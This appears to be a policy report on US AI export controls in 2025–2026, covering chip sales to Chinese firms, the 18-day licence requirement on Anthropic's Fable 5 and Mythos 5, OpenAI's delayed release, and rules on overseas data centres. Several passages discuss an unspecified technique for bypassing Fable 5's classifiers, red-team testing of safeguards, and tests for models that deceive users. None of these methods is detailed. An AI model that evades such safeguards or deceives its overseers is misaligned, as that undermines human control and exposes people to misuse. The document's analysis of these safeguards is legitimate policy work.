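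The exemption is therefore defensible only while open models are much less dangerous than the closed models the rule controls. That was a fair description in January 2025. In 2024, NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, observed that companies with open models did not always publish their most advanced models.

The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, the best closed models took full control of the target program about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models ran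 with some safeguards switched off, so the test compared the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

### The exemption returns in 2026

The US government made a similar exception in 2026. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release, according to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). Officials described it to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework left out open models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption was for models made by US companies.

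The White House did not publish the framework, so the details come from people who knew about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that it was still secret some time after officials finalised it in August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that developers are supposed to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing, and that the government can have access in the 30 days before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part. Open models might also face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

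This exemption should affect fewer decisions than the one in the Diffusion Rule. A lab that publishes its model avoids a government test and perhaps a few weeks' delay, which is too little to sway a lab that makes its money by selling access. The exemption could persuade a company such as Nvidia or Amazon, which already has commercial reasons to publish, but only if its model were good enough at hacking to need a review.

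An article in Tech Policy Press objects to this kind of exemption. Some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and companies had campaigned against them. Lawfare counts more than 230 companies and organisations behind an industry letter. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A test before publication would fit that view. It wouldn't require anyone to track downloads, and it would come at the last point when the developer can still decide not to publish.

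Doubts about how long an exemption will last may encourage publication more than the exemption does. A later rule can stop a lab from publishing its next model, but can't remove copies of one that people have already downloaded. A lab that wants its model to be open and fears a new restriction therefore has a reason to publish early, perhaps before it has finished testing. Companies buy chips before a ban for the same reason, though they can resell any they don't need.

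Unstable rules also make users want open models. The 18-day US control on Anthropic's most advanced models showed foreign customers that they could suddenly lose access to a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one protection, since a government or company can keep running a model it has already downloaded. They add that this protection is more exposed to politics than people assume, because the countries that produce the models could restrict future releases.

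## Chinese internet companies and the H20 and H200 reversals

The H20 ban of April 2025 took effect without notice, unlike the Diffusion Rule, which gave companies four months' notice and never took effect. The ban mainly affected China's big internet companies: ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Alibaba, which runs shopping sites and a cloud business; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. These companies train their own models and use them in many products, so they buy far more chips than DeepSeek. Over the next 20 months, the US government allowed sales of the H20 again and of the much stronger H200, while the Chinese government pressed the companies to buy neither.

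### Orders before the ban

The three companies had placed large H20 orders before April. IFP put their pending orders at more than $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips. April press reports gave lower figures of about one million chips, roughly a year's supply, worth over $12 billion. Only some of those chips had arrived.

Both sets of figures imply a price of $12,000 to $12,300 a chip, so they differ in how many chips the companies wanted. Nvidia's accounts fit the larger number better. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that it lost another $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next. Together these come to $15.1 billion. The match with the larger number may be partly luck, since the total covers all Chinese customers and includes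 a forecast. If the total is about right, buyers received about 370,000 chips, or 30% of what they wanted.

Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion of H20s to China in 2024 (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). At that rate, $16 billion of chips would have lasted 16 months, which looks like a stockpile, but demand was also rising. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, all three companies bought H20s, according to a Reuters report cited by Sternlicht. IFP rates the chip 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. If the companies' needs had doubled, the same order would have lasted eight months.

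The companies also had some warning. Before the ban, IFP mentioned reports that a rule covering the H20 might be ready. Chips that go straight into use cost little to hold, so under the stockpiling rule even a modest chance of a ban made it sensible to order early. But a company that was sure of a permanent ban would also have ordered early, so these orders are weak evidence about the effects of volatility.

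### Nvidia's losses

Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion because of the ban. It reused about $1 billion of materials, and the final charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. Customers outside China could buy better chips than the H20, and supply-chain researchers told Sternlicht that adapting the chips for other markets would be expensive. Selling them cheaply could also have reduced sales of Nvidia's newer products.

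Nvidia lost its H20 sales because of the ban itself, and would have lost them sooner or later however much notice it got. Most of the $4.5 billion write-down, however, came from the suddenness of the rule. It covered chips and parts that Nvidia already had or had promised to buy, and with a few months' notice the company could have delivered much of that stock and cut its orders. But those deliveries would have gone to the companies that Washington wanted to restrict, which is a good reason to give no notice.

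Nvidia has planned cautiously for China since then. It left the H20 out of its forecast in August 2025, even though it had licences to sell the chip. In November 2026 it still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). That caution has cost it little, because buyers elsewhere want more chips than it can make.

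### The H20 returns, and few companies buy it

The US government said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, and in August it issued licences in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's estimate that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s in total under those licences, or around 5,000 chips at the earlier price. The government's 15% share would be $9 million.

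The most obvious reason is that Beijing was urging companies to avoid the chip. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that large orders had never arrived and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to climateerinvest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

If volatility drives stockpiling, companies should rush to buy whenever sales reopen. They didn't in August 2025, but this is a poor test because their own government was telling them not to buy. Some may also have had enough chips from the spring. Even a strong fear of another American ban could therefore have had no visible effect on sales.

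### Many H200 licences, few H200s

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and the formal rule followed in January, along with the 25% tariff. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce supply for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

Chinese officials blocked the first shipments. AlgeriaTech, summarising press reports, says that Nvidia prepared about 80,000 H200s for China early in 2026 but that customs agents there had orders not to let them in.

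The US government kept issuing licences anyway. Between December and May, companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These included AMD's MI325X, its equivalent of the H200. The figures come from records that a House of Representatives committee released in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports approvals for 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The records, which date from 11 May, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

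Deliveries had started by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of that report, adds that Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. That exceeds the 75,000 in the May records, perhaps because of later licences. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland.

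By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China.

| Period | What companies sought or expected | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| H20, early 2025 | Orders of about $16 billion, or 1.3 million chips | About $4.6 billion, or 370,000 chips |
| H20, from August 2025 | Nvidia thought $2–5 billion possible in one quarter | About $60 million in total, or 5,000 chips |
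| H200 and AMD's equivalent, from December 2025 | Applications for 3.4 million chips; approval for 879,000 | About 10,000 H200s each for several large companies |

In its stock-exchange filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia attributed the low H200 sales to Chinese government restrictions, which it said kept it from selling everything it had licences for. This explanation deserves more weight than a remark to the press because it comes from a filing. Shipments of this generation of chips to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, and the company wrote off another $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of its financial year. The filing also helps rule out the American tariff as a cause of weak demand. Nvidia had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so it reduced Nvidia's profit on each chip without raising the price for Tencent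 or ByteDance.

The applications for 3.4 million chips are the closest thing to a rush after a reopening. They cover 2.6 times as many chips as the orders of early 2025, and the chips are far more powerful. But an application requires little and commits nobody to buy. Nvidia and AMD may both have applied to supply the same customer, and sellers who expected officials to approve only a fraction had reason to ask for too many. The applications are therefore evidence that Chinese companies wanted these chips, but not that they wanted extra chips to hold in reserve.

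Even a company with a licence could not count on getting its chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, so the pace of licensing depended partly on one official. In July he told Congress that there would be more regulation of chips and AI, without saying what kind. China went from blocking the H200 to admitting small batches. From mid-2025 on, American rules were usually looser than China's, and Beijing determined how many chips arrived.

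### How far ahead Tencent could plan

Tencent has talked about its chip supply on several earnings calls, so its statements can be followed over time.

In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had a strong stock of chips. He thought it had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. In August he again said that Tencent had enough chips for training, and that it had several options for inference. But in November Tencent said it would spend less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned, because it could not get enough AI chips.

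A year later, Lau said that supply restrictions, including new limits on chips that Chinese companies rent or install abroad, were a problem for every Chinese company. He said the restrictions would affect training and might delay Tencent's next model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). He also said that Chinese chips could fully handle inference for Tencent's models, and that all Chinese companies would probably rely on domestic suppliers eventually.

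The 2026 statement is more credible than the earlier ones because an executive whose supplies have just been cut off has a strong incentive to tell investors that the company has plenty, whereas admitting that a product may be late is awkward. Lau softened the news by predicting that Chinese suppliers would catch up. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) likewise summarised his view as being that the American embargo would slow AI down but domestic supply would follow.

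If both statements were accurate, Tencent's stock of chips protected its training plans for 18 months at most. Competitors with newer hardware may have raised the standard for new models, making a cluster that was good enough in 2025 inadequate even if the chips hadn't worn out or run short.

Tencent's claim about inference has some support. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that efficient models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash already ran well on Chinese chips, which were processing far more text than the company had expected a year before. 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* that Mitchell had not yet seen the restrictions hurt Tencent's cloud business. Tencent could therefore plan its products further ahead than its research.

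### Why Tencent's spending rose sixfold

Tencent's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 527% more than a year earlier. It equaled 39% of revenue and exceeded adjusted operating profit, which fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan. Mitchell said prepayments had been abnormally high in both the second and third quarters.

This could be stockpiling on a huge scale, but several other causes were at work.

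The first is the low base. A rise of 527% implies that Tencent spent only 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, when it couldn't get the chips it wanted. It had spent 36.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, 27.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and 19.1 billion in the second. The 2026 figure is 6.3 times the third-quarter spending, but only 3.4 times the four-quarter average of 24 billion.

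The fall in spending from 36.6 billion to 13 billion is consistent with a company buying heavily while it could and then having little to buy. However, spending was already falling before the April ban, and large equipment orders vary from quarter to quarter.

Demand for AI also grew quickly. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, brought in more than five times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The new assistant in WeChat had 30 million daily users, and Tencent wants to offer it to all 1.4 billion people who use the app. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, which faced no export controls, doubled in the year to July 2026.

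Equipment had also become more expensive, partly because memory prices had risen. Nvidia reported in its filing that high memory prices had held back sales of personal computers. Lau said that equipment prices were high in 2026, would stay high in 2027 and should fall substantially in 2028. A company buying only to stockpile spares would have a reason to wait until 2028, so Tencent must have wanted the equipment sooner or doubted that it could buy it later.

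A rough calculation shows how much these causes could explain. If Tencent's needs doubled, as the big cloud companies' purchases from Nvidia did, its spending would rise from the average of 24 billion yuan a quarter to 48 billion. If prices also rose by 30%, which is only a guess, it would spend about 62 billion. That leaves 19 billion, or 23% of the total, for stockpiling and for purchases that Tencent had put off in 2025. If its needs tripled instead, demand and prices would explain more than the whole amount.

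The American chips that Tencent received on the mainland can't have been a large part of its spending that quarter. If an H200 costs $30,000, Tencent's 10,000 chips would come to about 2 billion yuan, or 2.5% of the total. Most of the money must have gone to other things, perhaps Chinese chips, memory, buildings or equipment abroad.

The prepayments look more like a response to scarcity than to changing export rules. Tencent had signed long-term contracts, and Mitchell expected prepayments to fall as a result, or even to reverse in some quarters. Paying early moves a buyer up the queue when suppliers can't meet demand, but it's much less useful against an export ban, because a government can still stop the delivery after the buyer has paid. Nvidia, which has no trouble getting licences for its own supplies, raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single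 quarter. If Tencent's contracts were with Chinese suppliers, they would also protect it from US export controls, but a company facing a permanent ban would want the same protection.

The spending was not a reaction to the rule on overseas data centres, because the quarter ended on 30 September and the rule came out in mid-November. Tencent may still have feared that such a rule was coming.

Tencent probably bought some equipment early because it doubted its future access, but its 2026 spending is weak evidence for this. Its May 2025 statement about the chips it had in stock is better evidence, because it shows that Tencent already owned chips for models it had yet to train. Tencent was also making longer commitments by late 2026. It expected spending to stay near its peak through 2027, even as it became less sure when its next model would be ready.

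### What the companies did with the chips

The companies have disclosed little about how they used the chips they bought early. Tencent has given the most detail. In May 2025 Lau said Tencent would prioritize uses that made money immediately, such as advertising and content recommendation, followed by training language models.

Some H20s probably went to training, even though the chip is better at inference. IFP, which wanted H20 sales stopped, cites Tencent's own reports as a sign that the company trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them. IFP calculates that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to comply with US limits on supercomputers, and it suspects that Tencent used a larger one.

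As Chinese chips handle more inference, Tencent can keep more of its American chips for training. This would reduce the shortage's effect on its research, but evidently not enough to keep its next model on schedule.

None of the three companies has published how much of this computing power went to safety work, or whether that amount changed when the H20 was banned or the H200 became available. Purchase figures don't show this, because a company can use the same chip to train a model and to test it for dangerous behaviour. The possible delay to Tencent's next model doesn't show it either. If the delay comes only from training on fewer chips, the safety team may get no extra time with the finished model, and Tencent would be under more pressure to release it as soon as it was ready.

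## The 18-day export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026

Chinese companies struggled to get chips. Anthropic, an American lab, can buy them freely, but in June 2026 the US government barred it from offering its two newest models to foreigners. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models for all users. It described its safeguards before and after the order, so outsiders can see some of what the order changed.

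### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking or dangerous biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

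Anthropic had told officials about the coming release several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Government testers had helped look for weaknesses in the safeguards. On 2 June President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had said at the time that it was not introducing mandatory licensing.

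Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement. A report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the decision. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, who spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

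Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, what would persuade the Commerce Department to lift the control and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick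 reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Lutnick removed the control on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for the affected models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the control if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

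The control did damage largely because policy changed so suddenly. A law that made every lab wait 30 days for government testing would have kept Fable 5 off the market for longer, but Anthropic could have planned for it, and customers would not have started using a model that became unavailable after three days.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

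Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the authority that Lutnick claimed. He cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

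Lawyers called this new because the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Even the Diffusion Rule covered only model weights. The department had also never treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that running software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

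Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a program. She gets text back but never sees the model's weights or code. If she were working in Boston, the rules on "deemed exports" could apply, because they treat a release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer is such a release. The government could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But the rules don't count handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

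Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was more plausible. Some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

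The order also applied much more broadly than the regulation behind it, which concerned the intelligence services of a few hostile countries. It stopped a British hospital from using the model. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the government did not intend to cut off its allies, and that the worldwide reach was a by-product of the only legal tool available.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the control a week later with the legal question unresolved, so labs could not tell whether a court would uphold another such letter.

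### Was the order justified?

Anthropic's main argument was that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

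Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law guarded against political favouritism. The company wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also feared China would obtain the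 model and copy it.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the technique itself. It named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison, while officials published no evaluation. But Anthropic was judging its own product with a lot of money at stake, and officials had reason to worry about more than one technique. If outsiders could get past the safeguards within days, somebody might soon find a more dangerous way to do it. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief test, towards a method that would work across many kinds of attack.

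That broader worry is hard to reconcile with how the dispute ended. If the safeguards were weak in general, a fix for one technique should not have been enough to lift the control. If the danger was only that technique, the government should have been just as worried about the other models that could do the same things, but it left those alone. Perhaps officials mainly wanted Anthropic's cooperation on future releases, which they got.

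Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Trump administration makes the order even harder for other labs to interpret. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the export control as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. A lab that accepts the first explanation will try to stay on good terms with the White House, and one that accepts the second may say less in public about what its models can do, but neither response makes a model safer.

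### What Anthropic changed

The table separates the measures Anthropic had in place before the order from those it adopted or promised afterwards.

| Measure | When | Did the order cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers and engineers working on safeguards | The month before launch | No |
| Classifiers for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation; 30-day storage of customer data to detect misuse | At launch | No |
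| New classifier for the reported technique | During the suspension | Yes |
| Earlier and wider government access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Promised on 30 June | Partly; government testing had begun nearly two years before |
| Dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research with the government | Promised on 30 June | Probably in part |
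| A shared scale for how serious a safeguard failure is, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | Begun by 30 June | Probably |
| Round-the-clock monitoring of reported failures, and a new programme for outside researchers to submit them | Announced on 30 June | Probably; Anthropic had already run a bug bounty |

The staff increase is the largest change that Anthropic quantified, but it came too early to be a response to the export control. It also may not have increased safety work overall, because Anthropic moved the people from other teams and did not say which teams.

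The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but attackers may have others. If attackers chose at random among ten equally useful techniques, blocking one almost completely would cut their success by about 10%, and by less once they learned to use the other nine. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

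By Anthropic's account, its engineers spent part of those two weeks blocking something that was never dangerous. This diverted their effort to what the government had noticed. A sceptic of that account would call the work an overdue repair, but it would still have addressed only one technique.

The severity scale could be more useful. Anthropic proposed to score each failure on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, officials and labs would at least have had a common way to argue about whether to shut a model down, and labs would have known beforehand which failures to fix first.

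### Did safety investment rise?

The export control probably increased Anthropic's safety investment, but no one outside the company can estimate by how much. Anthropic did not disclose the size of the new teams or the amount of compute. If it took either from other safety projects, its total safety investment may not have changed.

The commitments also mostly address governments' concerns. Early access applies to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and the severity scale deals with people misusing a model for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests whether its models deceive users or pursue their own aims, but none of the four commitments specifically covers such tests.

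Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, provides a little more evidence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, and that it passes flagged requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does. Leaving out a dangerous skill is a more thorough precaution than filtering for it, and it means giving up something customers pay for. But Fable 5's users had been complaining about refusals since launch, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find a method that required fewer refusals.

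The order created a new incentive to invest in safety because it made safeguards a condition of selling the model. Suppose another shutdown would cost a lab $500 million in profit, and better safeguards would cut its probability from 20% to 10%. Those safeguards would be worth up to $50 million to the lab for that reason alone. But they would be worth nothing as insurance against a shutdown if the probability stayed at 20% whatever the lab did, because it depended on politics or on who called the White House. A strict rule with published standards creates the first case. The June order was closer to the second, since Anthropic lost its market three days after releasing what it called its strongest safeguards ever.

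Spending on what officials can see is a sensible response to that uncertainty. A lab that doesn't know the standard can still give the government early access, answer officials' calls quickly and fix whatever they complain about. Some of this makes models safer. For example, an extra month of outside testing might find a serious weakness the lab had missed.

Investors seem to have treated the shock as mostly temporary. After the control ended, a forecaster at FutureSearch raised a pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while the central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic still warned in its share prospectus that similar restrictions could return and badly damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely list possible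 risks in a prospectus, but few have already experienced one of them, as Anthropic had.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

On 16 June, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. Ten days later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The general release followed on 9 July, after the White House had cleared it, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The preview therefore delayed the general release by 13 days.

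OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI probably found the request easier to accept because Anthropic had refused one two weeks earlier and lost its market. Still, the executive order of 2 June already encouraged early access, so OpenAI might have agreed to something similar anyway. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

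OpenAI used the preview to continue testing its safeguards, so the delay allowed some safety work. It also reported using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for ways around those safeguards. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, could have supplied that much computing in three days with the chips it bought in 2021. OpenAI said it was putting more compute into safety than ever before but gave no earlier figure for comparison. It had spent "multiple weeks" testing and strengthening the model, so at least some of this work probably began before the Anthropic order.

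OpenAI had an obvious chance to win customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but it released its own model slowly. This shows no sign of the racing that some models of competition predict when a rival loses access. However, OpenAI moved slowly because the same government was watching it too. A control that credibly applied to only one lab might have led its rivals to release faster.

### Whether foreign customers switched to open models

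Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. American customers also lost access, but they had a vote in electing the government that imposed the control. Some European lawmakers called the cutoff a "kill switch" and renewed their demands for European AI.

Other suppliers of AI models moved quickly to offer alternatives. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the Chinese lab Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised Fugu Ultra as offering top performance "without the risk of export controls".

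Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. They are clearly right about Sakana's advertising. But training a model takes more than a day, so GLM-5.2 and Rio's model must have been almost ready when Lutnick sent his letter. At most, the order affected when the developers released them and how they described them.

Evidence that customers switched is much weaker. OpenRouter is a service that connects users to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of the text processed through it in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before June, so the order can't explain the trend. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or a ministry would do.

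The immediate effect may have been small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few customers depended on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems had more to lose, because no open model was as good at it. The longer-term effect could be larger. A company choosing a supplier for the next five years may accept a weaker model that it can keep, or pay for a second one as a reserve. To detect this, researchers would need to compare foreign and American customers' use of open models before and after 12 June, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

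## Moonshot and Z.ai after the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Tencent could fall back on chips it already owned and on income from games and advertising. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are much smaller companies that do little besides develop models, and both rent chips abroad. Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. A week after the US rule on overseas data centres took effect in November 2026, people close to the two labs were predicting delays.

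### Who now needs a licence

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. US officials confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement also covers their foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Moonshot therefore couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia without a licence.

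It could rent the chips, though. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under BIS's old advisory opinions on remote access, data centres could serve customers in countries where sending the chips required a licence.

The new rule narrows this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes this as treating remote access as an export, but the licence is for the chips, and the seller or operator must get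 it, not the lab.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model behind R1, on chips that calculate about as fast as the H200. With 760 chips, the same training would take five months. A lab can do useful experiments below the threshold, but it can't train a leading model quickly.

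Some examples show how the rule works.

| Situation | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German data centre buys H200s to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab | Yes |
| The same data centre rents out only 500, and has no other Chinese customers or linked sites | No |
| A data centre was already renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese lab before the rule | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| A Singaporean company buys H200s for use in Singapore, with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the location |
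| A data centre runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Not under the data-centre control |
| A Chinese company uses chips in a data centre in the United States | No |

Singapore is one of five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, along with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can still bring chips into these countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The last row of the table comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

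The exemption for recommendations helps companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but not labs like Moonshot that mainly build language models.

### What remains unclear

BIS will review applications case by case, so nobody yet knows how many it will approve. The threshold is also open to interpretation. Wiley describes it as computing power provided to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster as that provided to "companies". Two Chinese labs that each rent 500 H200s in the same building would exceed the limit only if their computing power were counted together.

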